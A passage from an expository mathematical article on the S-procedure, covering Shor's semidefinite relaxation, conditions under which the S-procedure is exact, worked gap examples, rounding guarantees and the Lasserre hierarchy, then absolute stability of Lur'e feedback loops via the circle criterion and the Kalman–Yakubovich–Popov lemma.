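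where $\bar x$ is the mean of $x$ and $X_{ij}$ is the average of $x_ix_j$. Write $\langle M,Z\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of two matrices. The average of $f$ is then $\langle H_f,Z\rangle$. Every positive semidefinite $Z$ with a 1 in the upper left corner comes from some random point, because $X-\bar x\bar x^\top$ is then positive semidefinite and can serve as a covariance matrix. The lowest average of $f$ is therefore the value of a semidefinite program:

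$$\text{minimise }\langle H_f,Z\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle H_i,Z\rangle\le0\ (i=1,\dots,m),\quad Z_{00}=1,\quad Z\succeq0.$$

This is *Shor's relaxation*, named after the Ukrainian mathematician Naum Shor. Optimisers usually derive it by *lifting*, as *Sparse Cuts for the Positive Semidefinite Cone* (2026) does. They replace each product $x_ix_j$ with a new variable $X_{ij}$, which makes the objective and all the constraints linear. The only difficulty left is the requirement that $X_{ij}$ equal $x_ix_j$, or equivalently that $Z$ have rank one. Dropping this requirement gives the program above.

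The multipliers come from the same problem by Lagrangian duality. To minimise $f$ subject to $g_i\le0$, fix some $y_i\ge0$ and minimise $f+\sum y_ig_i$ over all $x$, without constraints. The result is a lower bound on the true minimum. The *Lagrangian dual* is the search for the multipliers that give the best such bound, which is exactly what the S-procedure does. If $E$ is the matrix with a 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, the dual reads

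$$\text{maximise }d\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_f-dE+\sum_i y_iH_i\succeq0,\quad y_i\ge0.$$

Its own dual is Shor's relaxation. For any $Z$ and any multipliers that meet their conditions,

$$\langle H_f,Z\rangle-d=\Big\langle H_f-dE+\sum_iy_iH_i,\ Z\Big\rangle-\sum_iy_i\langle H_i,Z\rangle\ \ge\ 0,$$

since the inner product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. So no multiplier can prove a bound above the relaxation's value. If some point satisfies all the constraints strictly, the two programs have the same value. To see that the relaxation then has a strict point as well, Pólik and Terlaky add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the rank-one matrix of the strict point. Nguyen and colleagues also show that, for fixed constraints, the S-procedure proves every true quadratic claim if and only if no quadratic objective has a gap.

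### Why one constraint is safe

With one constraint, every counterexample on average yields an ordinary one. The reason is a lemma of Jos Sturm and Shuzhong Zhang. Let $Z$ be positive semidefinite of rank $r$, and let $G$ be a symmetric matrix with $\langle G,Z\rangle\le0$. Then there are vectors $p_1,\dots,p_r$ such that

$$Z=\sum_{j=1}^r p_jp_j^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_j^\top Gp_j\le0\ \text{ for every } j.$$

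To prove it, start with any decomposition of $Z$ into $r$ such terms. The numbers $p_j^\top Gp_j$ add up to $\langle G,Z\rangle\le0$, so if one of them is positive, another is negative. Call the two vectors $p$ and $q$, and replace them by

$$\frac{p+\alpha q}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{q-\alpha p}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}.$$

This leaves $pp^\top+qq^\top$ unchanged for every $\alpha$. $G(p+\alpha q)$ is positive for $\alpha=0$ and negative for large $\alpha$, so it is zero for some $\alpha$. We set that vector aside and repeat with the rest. Each round produces one more vector where $G$ is zero, so the process ends.

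Suppose that $\langle H_g,Z\rangle\le0$ and $\langle H_f,Z\rangle<0$. The lemma with $G=H_g$ gives vectors $p_j$ that all satisfy the constraint. At least one of them makes $f$ negative, since the sum $\sum_j p_j^\top H_f p_j=\langle H_f,Z\rangle$ is negative. Dividing that vector by its first entry gives a counterexample. If the first entry is zero, a small step towards the Slater point makes it nonzero. This proves the S-lemma again.

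The exchange of $p$ and $q$ has only one free number, $\alpha$, and the constraint uses it up. With two constraints, the $\alpha$ that puts one right may spoil the other. A theorem of Gábor Pataki turns this into a count. If Shor's relaxation with $m$ constraints has an optimal solution, it has one whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}2\le m+1.$$

A matrix of rank $r$ can vary in $r(r+1)/2$ independent ways while staying positive semidefinite. If $r(r+1)/2$ exceeds the number of conditions, some variation preserves them all, and we can follow it until the rank drops. The inequality forces rank one for $m=1$, but allows rank two for $m=2$ and rank 13 for $m=100$.

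### Three signs and three vectors

The best-known gap occurs with three variables that can each be $1$ or $-1$. Consider

$$s=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3\qquad\text{with}\qquad x_1^2=x_2^2=x_3^2=1.$$

Two of the three signs must agree, so the smallest value of $s$ is $1-1-1=-1$. The S-procedure proves only $s\ge-\tfrac32$, with the certificate

$$s+\tfrac32+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^3(x_i^2-1)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2.$$

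Shor's relaxation shows that no better certificate exists. It replaces the three signs with unit vectors and each product $x_ix_j$ with an inner product. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise inner products of $-\tfrac12$, which add up to $-\tfrac32$. Unit vectors on a line cannot do this because two of them would have to coincide. The same example can be written with random numbers instead of vectors. If $\theta$ is a uniformly random angle and $x_i=\sqrt2\cos(\theta+120^\circ i)$, then each $x_i^2$ averages 1, and $x_1+x_2+x_3$ is always zero.

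Since the constraints in this example are equations, one might blame the missing strict point. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski constructed an example that has one, which Pólik and Terlaky reprint. The claim is $x^\top Ax\ge0$ and the constraints are $x^\top B_ix\le0$, with

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&1.1&1.1\\1.1&1&1.1\\1.1&1.1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad B_1=\begin{bmatrix}-2.1&&\\&1&\\&&1\end{bmatrix},$$

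and with $B_2$ and $B_3$ the same as $B_1$ except that $-2.1$ stands in the second or third place. The point $(1,1,1)$ satisfies all three constraints strictly.

The survey checks the claim with a plot, but a short calculation is enough. We have

$$x^\top Ax=1.1\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2-0.1\,\|x\|^2,\qquad x^\top B_ix=\|x\|^2-3.1\,x_i^2.$$

The case $x=0$ is trivial, and otherwise we can scale $x$ so that $\|x\|^2=3.1$. The constraints then mean $x_i^2\ge1$ for each $i$, and since the three squares add up to 3.1, none exceeds 1.1. So every $|x_i|$ lies between 1 and 1.049. Whatever the signs, $|x_1+x_2+x_3|$ is at least $1+1-1.049=0.951$, and hence

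$$x^\top Ax\ \ge\ 1.1\cdot0.951^2-0.31\ >\ 0.68.$$

The claim is true with room to spare, yet no multipliers prove it. Take

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{bmatrix},$$

which is positive semidefinite. It has $\langle A,X\rangle=-0.6$ and $\langle B_i,X\rangle=-0.2$ for each $i$. Any combination $A+\sum y_iB_i$ with $y_i\ge0$ therefore has a negative inner product with $X$, so it can't be positive semidefinite. Up to a factor of 2, $X$ is the matrix of the three vectors at 120 degrees.

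Pólik and Terlaky quote a theorem that gives a weaker conclusion for $m\le n$ homogeneous constraints. If the claim is true, there are multipliers $y_i\ge0$ for which $A+\sum y_iB_i$ has at most $m-1$ negative eigenvalues. For $m=1$ this is the S-lemma. For $m=3$ the bound is two negative eigenvalues, and the matrix $A$ above has exactly two.

### When one point can replace the average

The S-procedure is exact whenever we can turn a random counterexample into a single point that does at least as well, and sometimes there is an explicit method for doing so.

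If $f$ and all the $g_i$ are convex, the mean satisfies every constraint and has $f<0$, because a convex function's value at the mean is at most its average value. Kojima, Kim and Arima (2026), in *Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations*, state this in matrix form: the mean $\bar x$ in any optimal $Z$ is an optimal point of the original problem, whatever the rank of $Z$.

If all the functions are instead weighted sums of squares plus constants, their matrices are diagonal, and replacing each variable by its root mean square, $\sqrt{X_{ii}}$, reproduces every average exactly. Equivalently, the functions are linear in $z_i=x_i^2$, so the Farkas lemma applies. The same argument works if the matrices merely commute, since a single rotation then makes them all diagonal. Derinkuyu and Pınar credit Alexander Fradkov with the corresponding convexity theorem of 1973.

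Diagonal matrices aren't enough when there are linear terms, as $x-x^2$ shows. *On semidefinite descriptions for convex hulls of quadratic programs* (Wang and Kılınç-Karzan, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a stronger property, that the relaxation describes the convex hull of all points on or above the graph of $f$ over the permitted region. These are the first such conditions, even for diagonal matrices.

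The root mean square also works when, in $f$ and in every $g_i$, the coefficients of the linear terms and of the products $x_ix_j$ with $i \ne j$ are zero or negative. The coefficients of the squares may have any sign. The average of $x_ix_j$ is at most $\sqrt{X_{ii}X_{jj}}$, and the mean of $x_i$ is at most $\sqrt{X_{ii}}$, so moving to the root mean square cannot raise any of the functions.

Other patterns reduce to this one if we replace some variables by their negatives. Two variables are linked if their product appears in the problem, and a linear term links its variable to the constant 1. If each link's coefficients have the same sign throughout the problem and the links form no cycle, we can make all these coefficients negative by such replacements. In the three-sign example, the links form a triangle with positive coefficients. Each replacement changes two of the three signs, so an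 odd number of positive links always remains, and that problem has a gap.

### When the set of values is convex

The remaining exact cases rely on convexity theorems, as Yakubovich's proof did. If every matrix is a linear combination of the same two matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and there are no linear terms, then each constraint is a linear inequality in the pair $(x^\top A_1x,\ x^\top A_2x)$. By Dines's theorem, these pairs form a convex set, so the average pair is also in the set and a single $x$ produces it. This argument works for any number of constraints.

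In 1998, Boris Polyak proved that the S-procedure can be exact for two constraints with general matrices. Let $f$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ be homogeneous quadratic functions plus constants, in at least three variables. The S-procedure is exact if some linear combination of the two constraint matrices is positive definite and some point satisfies both constraints strictly. The proof uses Louis Brickman's 1961 theorem that, in three or more dimensions, the pairs of values two quadratic forms take on the unit sphere form a convex set. A change of variables turns the positive definite combination into $\|x\|^2$, so the points where it has a given positive value form a sphere.

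On a circle Brickman's theorem is false. The pairs $(x_1^2-x_2^2,\ 2x_1x_2)$ trace out the circle itself, without its interior. Polyak's result fails with it in dimension two if the positive definite combination has to involve $f$. The opening example, with an extra variable $\tau$ in place of 1, becomes

$$x^2-\tau^2\le0,\quad -x\tau\le0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x\tau-x^2\ge0.$$

The claim is true, and weights of $-2$ for $f$, $-1$ for $g_1$ and $-2$ for $g_2$ give the positive definite form $x^2+\tau^2$, but no multipliers exist. For functions without constants in three or more variables, a positive definite combination like this would have guaranteed that multipliers exist.

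*Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications* (Hoang and Nguyen, October 2026) removed the restriction on dimension. The result requires that some combination of the three matrices, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, is positive semidefinite. If this holds and there is a strict point, the S-procedure with two constraints is exact in any number of variables. The matrix condition holds whenever one of the three matrices is positive semidefinite, and therefore whenever one constraint is an ellipsoid centred at the origin. In the example with $\tau$, no such combination exists.

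Hoang and Nguyen's proof finds, for every positive semidefinite $X$, a single $x$ with $x^\top A_ix\le\langle A_i,X\rangle$ for all three matrices. A counting argument like Pataki's first reduces the rank of $X$ to at most two. Symmetric 2×2 matrices have three degrees of freedom, so one can lower one of the three values while holding the other two fixed. The condition on the weights guarantees that, for at least one of the values, this ends at a matrix of rank one. They also show that linear terms can destroy the convexity. In one variable, the functions $-2t^2+3t$, $t^2-t$ and $t^2-3t$ have a nonconvex enlarged set of values, although two of the functions are convex.

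The two-constraint theorem has a use in error estimation. Suppose that two measurement errors $u$ and $v$ satisfy $u^\top A_1u\le1$ and $v^\top A_2v\le1$, with $A_1$ and $A_2$ positive definite. Does the ellipsoid $w^\top A_0w\le1$ contain every possible sum $w=u+v$? It does if and only if there are $y_1,y_2\ge0$ with $y_1+y_2\le1$ and

$$\begin{bmatrix}y_1A_1-A_0&-A_0\\-A_0&y_2A_2-A_0\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

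The S-procedure can handle more constraints without losing information when the variables are complex. If $z=p+iq$ and $A$ is a real symmetric matrix, then $z^*Az=p^\top Ap+q^\top Aq$ (where $z^*$ is the conjugate transpose), so a matrix of rank two already corresponds to a single complex point. Without linear terms, the matrix only has to match the values of $f$ and the $m$ constraints. Rank three would be needed only if there were at least six of these values, so up to four constraints cause no loss. If the matrices have complex entries, only up to two constraints are safe without further assumptions. *On the tightness of an SDP relaxation for homogeneous QCQP* (2023) examines problems with three real or four complex constraints, where exactness depends on the data.

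Symmetry helps in the same way. If every matrix consists of $k$ identical diagonal blocks, then $x$ splits into $k$ parts whose contributions add up, and a solution of rank $k$ for one block gives a single point for the whole problem. *On the tightness of SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (Wang and Kılınç-Karzan, 2019) proves that the relaxation is exact when the blocks repeat enough times.

Linear inequalities are harder to accommodate than they look. Take a ball $\|x\|^2\le r^2$ cut by inequalities $b_i^\top x\le\beta_i$, and let $f=x^\top Ax+a^\top x$, where the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ is negative. Nguyen and colleagues prove exactness, given a strict point, if some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies

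$$Av=\lambda v,\qquad a^\top v\le0,\qquad b_i^\top v\le0\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The function $F=f-\lambda(\|x\|^2-r^2)$ is convex and never exceeds $f$ in the ball. From any permitted point we can move along $v$ until we reach the sphere, without breaking a linear constraint or raising $F$. So $F$ has a minimiser on the sphere, where $F=f$, and the convex problem has the same minimum as the original. For $x-x^2$, we need $v\le0$ to avoid raising $F$. The linear constraint $x\le0$ also requires $v\le0$, but $x\ge0$ requires $v\ge0$, so no nonzero $v$ meets both conditions.

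Two further papers from September 2026 weaken the usual assumptions. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* needs a change of variables that makes the constraint matrices diagonal. The objective's matrix need not become diagonal, but the signs of its blocks must satisfy a condition. *Sharp Quadratic Majorants of Weighted Power Means of Quadratic Forms* shows for a related problem that it is enough for the lowest value of one form to be a convex function of the prescribed values of the others, even if the whole set of values is not convex.

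### Building exact problems from exact parts

Large problems rarely fit one of these classes as a whole, but their parts may. Kojima and colleagues consider problems whose variables fall into separate groups, with an objective and constraints that are sums of one term per group. The groups interact only by sharing the constraints' right-hand sides. Suppose each group's relaxation is exact for every share of the right-hand sides that gives it a finite value. Then the relaxation of the whole problem is also exact if it has an optimal solution. That solution assigns a share to each group, and each group's matrix must be optimal for its share, since otherwise we could improve the whole by improving that group. Because each group's relaxation is exact, the optimal value of the whole relaxation is a sum of the groups' true minima.

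Convex parts and parts with suitable sign patterns qualify, because their exactness doesn't depend on the constants in the constraints. *Extending Exact Convex Relaxations of Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) instead starts from one exact problem and adds constraints in the same variables.

The same three researchers later allowed the groups to overlap in *Local-to-Global Exactness of SDP Relaxations for Sparse QCQPs* (Kojima, Kim and Arima, 2026). The groups come from a graph that links variables whose product occurs in the problem, with extra links added so that every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut. If each group's relaxation has a rank-one solution for the values that the global solution assigns to that group, the whole relaxation has one too. To make this usable, the paper assumes that any two groups share at most one variable. The groups then have to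 agree only on that variable's square, and we can match the signs afterwards by negating all the variables in a group. If two groups shared two variables, they would also have to agree on the variables' product, which exact relaxations of the individual groups don't guarantee.

### Checking a solved problem

Even outside the known classes, a particular problem may have no gap. If the solver returns an optimal $Z$ of rank one, then $Z = (1,x)(1,x)^\top$, where $x$ satisfies all the constraints and attains the bound, so the relaxation is exact for that problem and $x$ is optimal. In floating-point arithmetic, the test for rank one is whether one eigenvalue of $Z$ is much larger than the rest.

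A solution matrix of rank higher than one does not show whether there is a gap. If two points are both optimal, any average of their matrices is also optimal and has rank two, and interior-point solvers tend to return such averages. If the original problem approaches its lowest value without reaching it, there may be no rank-one solution even when there is no gap. For any point $x$ that satisfies the constraints, the gap is at most $f(x)$ minus the proved bound, so it is often more practical to look for a good $x$ with an ordinary local search.

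### How large the loss can be

In general, the gap is not limited to any fixed percentage of the true minimum. In the opening example, the true minimum is 0 and the bound is $-1$. Some families of problems do have guarantees, and their proofs all use a random choice to turn the relaxation's matrix into an actual point.

The most famous result concerns maximum cut. The relaxation replaces the sign that marks each node's group with a unit vector, and a link whose vectors form an angle $\theta$ contributes $\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)$. Michel Goemans and David Williamson (1995) cut the space with a random plane through the origin and gave each node a sign according to its side. The plane separates the two vectors with probability $\theta/\pi$, which is at least 0.878 times $\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)$ for every angle, so the average cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's value. The maximum cut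 is at least as large as the average, so the S-procedure's upper bound is at most 14% too high. The same holds if the links have nonnegative weights. For a triangle, the bound is 2.25 and the true maximum is 2.

Yurii Nesterov (1998) applied the same rounding to the maximum of $x^\top Qx$ over vectors $x$ with entries $\pm1$, for any positive semidefinite $Q$. The true maximum is at least $2/\pi\approx0.637$ times the bound. After rounding, the average of $x_ix_j$ is $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin X_{ij}$, and the matrix with entries $\arcsin X_{ij}-X_{ij}$ is positive semidefinite, which gives the factor $2/\pi$.

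If $Q$ may have negative eigenvalues, the known guarantee is weaker and depends on the size of the problem. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Cornelis Roos proved an *approximate S-lemma* in 2002 for robust optimisation, where a design has to tolerate every data error in an intersection of ellipsoids. In the version that Derinkuyu and Pınar present, the problem is to maximise $y^\top Ry$ subject to $y^\top R_ky\le1$ for $k=1,\dots,K$. The $R_k$ are positive semidefinite with a positive definite sum, while $R$ is any symmetric matrix. Then

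$$\text{true maximum}\ \le\ \text{bound}\ \le\ 2\log\Big(6\sum_{k=1}^K\operatorname{rank}R_k\Big)\cdot\text{true maximum}.$$

For the cube $|y_i|\le1$ in 100 dimensions, the factor is $2\log600\approx12.8$. The proof uses a random $y$ for which $y^\top Ry$ always equals the relaxation's value and each constraint holds on average. With positive probability, no constraint's quadratic form exceeds its limit by more than the logarithmic factor, so some outcome of $y$ satisfies every constraint once it is scaled down.

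### Multiplying constraints

We can often reduce the gap by adding constraints that follow from the ones already there. Logically they are redundant, but a random point can satisfy the old constraints on average and violate the new ones. Take the earlier claim that $uv\ge1$ if $u\ge1$ and $v\ge1$, which had no certificate. The product of the two nonnegative quantities $u-1$ and $v-1$ is nonnegative as well, so we may add the constraint $-(u-1)(v-1)\le0$. Multipliers of 1 for all three constraints now prove the claim:

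$$(uv-1)-(u-1)(v-1)+(1-u)+(1-v)=0.$$

In the opening example, $x^2\le1$ implies $x\le1$ by the S-lemma, and the product of $x\ge0$ with $1-x\ge0$ is the claim itself.

One such product is always enough when a single linear inequality $h^\top x\le\alpha$ joins a single convex constraint $g\le0$. Sturm and Zhang proved that, given a strict point, every true claim then has a certificate

$$f(x)+y\,g(x)+(u^\top x-u_0)(h^\top x-\alpha)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every }x,$$

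where $y\ge0$ and the affine function $u^\top x-u_0$ is nonnegative wherever $g\le0$. The linear constraint thus gets a multiplier that varies with $x$. With more linear constraints there is no such guarantee, and the number of products grows quickly: 100 linear inequalities have 4,950 pairs.

The natural extension is to let every multiplier be a polynomial. To keep it nonnegative, we require it to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, a condition that a semidefinite program can handle. A certificate for the bound $d$ is then an identity

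$$f-d+\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,g_i=\sigma_0,$$

where $\sigma_0,\dots,\sigma_m$ are sums of squares. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ are constants, this is the S-procedure. For a constraint that is an equation, the multiplier can be any polynomial.

Degree four is enough to close the gap in the three-sign example. When $x_i^2=1$ for each $i$, expanding the square of $s=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$ gives $s^2=3+2s$, and therefore

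$$s+1=\tfrac14(s+1)^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

This proves that the true minimum is $-1$. Away from the permitted points, the two sides differ by a sum of terms, each a polynomial multiplier times $x_i^2-1$.

Jean-Bernard Lasserre organised these certificates into a hierarchy. At order $k$, the polynomials in the identity have degree at most $2k$, so for quadratic problems the S-procedure is order 1. The bounds never get worse as $k$ increases, and they converge to the true minimum if one of the constraints confines $x$ to a ball (Stilck França and Mai, 2025, *Quantum speed-ups for solving semidefinite relaxations of polynomial optimization*).

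Raising the order makes the problem much larger. At order $k$ with $n$ variables, the main matrix has one row for each monomial of degree up to $k$, or $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows in total. For 100 variables, that is 101 rows at order 1, 5,151 at order 2 and 176,851 at order 3. The identity must also match in every coefficient, of which there are about 4.6 million at order 2. Stilck França and Mai estimate that the running time of one family of classical methods is roughly $n^{3k}$ for a fixed accuracy. Their quantum algorithm would reduce this to about $n^k$ under additional assumptions, but its running time grows with a high power of the accuracy demanded.

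For this reason, practical methods usually stay at order 1 and add a few well-chosen products, as some verifiers of ReLU networks do. Another option is to split the region into pieces and prove a bound on each. General-purpose solvers such as BARON, Gurobi and SCIP do this by solving a relaxation on each piece and subdividing the pieces where the gap is still too large.

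## Stability of a feedback loop with one nonlinearity

The S-procedure grew out of a problem that two Soviet researchers, Anatoly Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov, posed in 1944. A linear system sends a signal $v$ to a single nonlinear component, and the component's output $w$ acts back on the system:

$$\dot x=Ax+Bw,\qquad v=Cx,\qquad w=\varphi(v).$$

The *state* $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers that describes the system at a given moment, such as positions and speeds, and $\dot x$ is its rate of change. The signals $v$ and $w$ are single numbers. The engineer knows the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ exactly but knows the function $\varphi$, which might describe a valve or a saturating motor, only roughly. If $\varphi(0)=0$, the system can rest at $x=0$. The engineer wants to prove that it returns there from every starting state.

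Lur'e and Postnikov assumed only that the graph of $\varphi$ lies between two lines through the origin. This is the *sector condition*. If the lines have slopes $\alpha<\beta$, it reads

$$\alpha v^2\le vw\le\beta v^2,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad(w-\alpha v)(w-\beta v)\le0.$$

The saturating motor from the first section satisfies it with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. According to Liberzon's *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, B. V. Bulgakov had already described a component this way in 1942, in a study of unwanted oscillations.

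A loop is *absolutely stable* if it returns to rest for every $\varphi$ in the sector. Engineers want this stronger property because components change with age, and a proof for the whole sector stays valid as long as the worn component's graph still lies between the two lines.

### Lyapunov functions

Every $\varphi$ gives different equations of motion, so solving them doesn't help here. Around 1890 Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without solving the equations. His method is to find a function $V(x)$ that is zero at $x=0$, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion of the system. The energy of a machine with friction often behaves like this. For the proof to cover every starting state, $V$ must also grow without limit as $x$ does. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) traces this requirement to work by Nikolai Krasovsky.

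The simplest candidates are quadratic, $V(x)=x^\top Px$, where $P$ is positive definite (written $P\succ0$). Such a $V$ always grows without limit. Its rate of change is $2x^\top P\dot x$, which for a purely linear system $\dot x=Ax$ equals $x^\top(A^\top P+PA)x$. Lyapunov showed that the linear system is stable if and only if some $P$ satisfies

$$P\succ0,\qquad A^\top P+PA\prec0,$$

where $\prec0$ means that the negative of the matrix is positive definite. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, call this the first LMI in the analysis of dynamical systems. It needs no search. Choose any $Q\succ0$ and solve the linear equations $A^\top P+PA=-Q$. If the system is stable, the solution $P$ is positive definite.

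### The circle criterion

With the nonlinear component in the loop, the rate of change of $V$ depends on $w$ as well as $x$. $V$ decreases when

$$f(x,w)=-2x^\top P(Ax+Bw)>0.$$

The sector condition, with $v=Cx$, becomes

$$g(x,w)=(w-\alpha Cx)(w-\beta Cx)\le0.$$

Both functions are quadratic in the $n+1$ numbers $(x,w)$, and $\varphi$ no longer appears in either. We want to prove that $f(x,w)>0$ for every $(x,w)\ne0$ with $g(x,w)\le0$.

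This is an implication with one constraint, though its claim is strict. The matching relative of the S-lemma, for two nonstrict inequalities, gives numbers $y_0,y_1\ge0$ such that $y_0f+y_1g$ is positive except at the origin. We can rule out $y_0=0$, because $g$ is negative wherever $w$ lies strictly between $\alpha v$ and $\beta v$. Dividing by $y_0$ leaves one multiplier $y$. It can't be zero either, since $f(0,w)=0$ for every $w$. The claim is therefore true exactly when some $y>0$ satisfies

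$$\begin{bmatrix}-A^\top P-PA+y\alpha\beta\,C^\top C&-PB-\tfrac12y(\alpha+\beta)C^\top\\[2pt]-B^\top P-\tfrac12y(\alpha+\beta)C&y\end{bmatrix}\succ0.$$

This is the matrix form of the *circle criterion*, which Pólik and Terlaky derive in the same way. The matrix entries are linear in $P$ and $y$ together, so a semidefinite program can search simultaneously for the Lyapunov function and the proof that it decreases.

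The LMI needs the additional requirement $P\succ0$, which Pólik and Terlaky's printed theorem omits. For example, the system $\dot x=x+w$ with $v=x$ and the sector from 0 to 1 is unstable, but it satisfies the LMI with $P=-1$ and $y=2$, since $f+yg=2x^2+2w^2$ is positive. Here $V=-x^2$ decreases because $|x|$ grows. The requirement holds automatically if the loop is stable for at least one linear component $w=hv$ with $\alpha\le h\le\beta$, because the LMI implies Lyapunov's inequality for that linear loop, which forces $P\succ0$.

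### A loop with one state

Consider

$$\dot x=-ax+w,\qquad v=x,$$

with $w$ in the sector from 0 to 1. The term $-ax$ pulls the state back to zero, and the component pushes it away. With $P=1$, so that $V=x^2$,

$$f+yg=2ax^2-2xw+y(w^2-xw).$$

By the 2×2 test, this is positive away from the origin if $y>0$ and $2ay>\tfrac14(2+y)^2$, that is, if

$$a>\frac{(2+y)^2}{8y}.$$

The multiplier $y=1$ proves stability for $a>1.125$. The best choice is $y=2$, which proves it for $a>1$, with the certificate

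$$f+2g=2(a-1)x^2+2(x-w)^2.$$

No method can prove stability for the whole sector when $a\le1$, because the sector includes $w=x$, which gives $\dot x=(1-a)x$, and $x$ then doesn't return to zero. The saturating motor also fails to bring $x$ back to zero. With $a=\tfrac12$, for example, any small positive $x$ grows toward 2, where the pull of $-ax=-1$ balances the motor's maximum output of 1.

The same calculation can bound how well a stable loop performs. Suppose that we want to limit the total squared deviation $\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt$. If $V=px^2$ always falls at a rate of at least $x^2$, this integral cannot exceed the starting value $px(0)^2$. The claim is now $-2px(-ax+w)-x^2\ge0$, and the multiplier $y=2p$ proves it for $p\ge1/(2(a-1))$. Hence

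$$\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt\ \le\ \frac{x(0)^2}{2(a-1)},$$

with equality for $w=x$. Boyd and colleagues give LMIs for several bounds of this kind, for example on the set of states that a disturbance of limited energy can reach.

Sometimes an engineer knows that every chord of the graph of $\varphi$ has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is a stronger condition than the sector condition. Under this *slope restriction*, the difference between two motions of the loop obeys the same linear equation, and the differences in $v$ and $w$ satisfy the sector condition. The circle criterion then shows that any two motions approach each other exponentially, even if the same outside signal drives both. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo, 2023) credits Yakubovich with one of the first results of this type, for systems under periodic forcing.

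### From matrices to frequencies

Nobody in the 1960s could solve large LMIs. Engineers could, however, measure and plot how a linear system responds to sine waves. If $w$ is a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, a stable linear system settles into an oscillation of the same frequency. In complex notation, its output is $v=G(i\omega)w$, where

$$G(s)=C(sI-A)^{-1}B$$

is the system's *transfer function*. The size of $G(i\omega)$ is the ratio of the two amplitudes, and its angle is the phase shift.

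Over one full period, the state returns to its starting value and so does $V$. The average of $f$, the rate at which $V$ falls, is therefore zero, whatever $P$ is. If $f+yg$ is positive at every nonzero point, the average of $g$ must then be positive for every sine wave. Written out, this is

$$1-(\alpha+\beta)\operatorname{Re}G(i\omega)+\alpha\beta\,|G(i\omega)|^2>0\quad\text{for every real }\omega.$$

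The matrix $P$ no longer appears. This shows that the frequency condition is necessary. The *Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma* shows that it is also sufficient, so a suitable $P$ exists if the condition holds at every frequency.

In general form, let $A$ have no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis, and let $M$ be any symmetric matrix whose bottom right entry is positive. Then some symmetric $P$ satisfies

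$$\begin{bmatrix}-A^\top P-PA&-PB\\-B^\top P&0\end{bmatrix}+M\succ0$$

if and only if

$$\begin{bmatrix}(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B\\1\end{bmatrix}^*M\begin{bmatrix}(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B\\1\end{bmatrix}>0\quad\text{for every real }\omega.$$

For the circle criterion, $M$ is $y$ times the matrix of $g$. Yakubovich proved the lemma for strict inequalities in 1962, and Rudolf Kalman proved the nonstrict case in 1963. The nonstrict version also requires $(A,B)$ to be *controllable*, meaning that some input $w$ can steer the state anywhere.

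The circle criterion gets its name from the frequency condition. If $0<\alpha<\beta$, the condition requires the curve of $G(i\omega)$ in the complex plane to stay outside a disc whose diameter runs along the real axis from $1/\beta$ to $1/\alpha$. (Many textbooks write the feedback as $w=-\varphi(v)$, which puts the disc in the left half-plane.) If $\alpha=0$, the disc becomes a half-plane and the condition becomes $\operatorname{Re}G(i\omega)<1/\beta$. In the example with one state, $G(i\omega)=1/(i\omega+a)$. Its real part has its maximum, $1/a$, at $\omega=0$, so the condition again gives $a>1$.

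For a system with ten states, $P$ has 55 unknown entries, and the lemma lets us check one curve instead of finding them. The lemma is also useful in the other direction, because it turns a condition at infinitely many frequencies into a single matrix inequality. Gusev's *A Generalization and a New Proof of the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma* includes a third equivalent statement, that the *Lur'e equation* has a solution. In the ordinary case, this equation is an algebraic Riccati equation, a quadratic matrix equation that standard software solves using eigenvalues.

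The proofs of the lemma and the S-procedure are also related. Averaging over a sine wave is a case of the averaging argument from the previous section, and the lemma shows that this case has no gap. *Kalman-Popov-Yakubovich lemma and the S-procedure* (Gusev and Likhtarnikov, 2006) reviews then-recent work that derives the lemma from theorems on when the S-procedure is lossless.

### Stable loops without a quadratic Lyapunov function

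The circle criterion is exact for a given $P$. If no multiplier exists, then $V$ fails to decrease at some nonzero pair $(x,w)$ in the sector. Such a pair satisfies $w=hv$ for some slope $h$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so $V$ also fails to decrease when the component is linear with slope $h$. The criterion therefore succeeds exactly when a single $P$ satisfies Lyapunov's inequality for every linear loop $\dot x=(A+hBC)x$ with $\alpha\le h\le\beta$. The inequality is linear in $h$, so checking $h=\alpha$ and $h=\beta$ is enough.

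But a $V$ that decreases for every slope also decreases if the slope changes from moment to moment. A quadratic Lyapunov function thus proves more than Lur'e and Postnikov asked for, and a loop can be absolutely stable without having one. A mass on two springs is an example:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad\dot x_2=-x_1-cx_2-w,\qquad w=\varphi(x_1).$$

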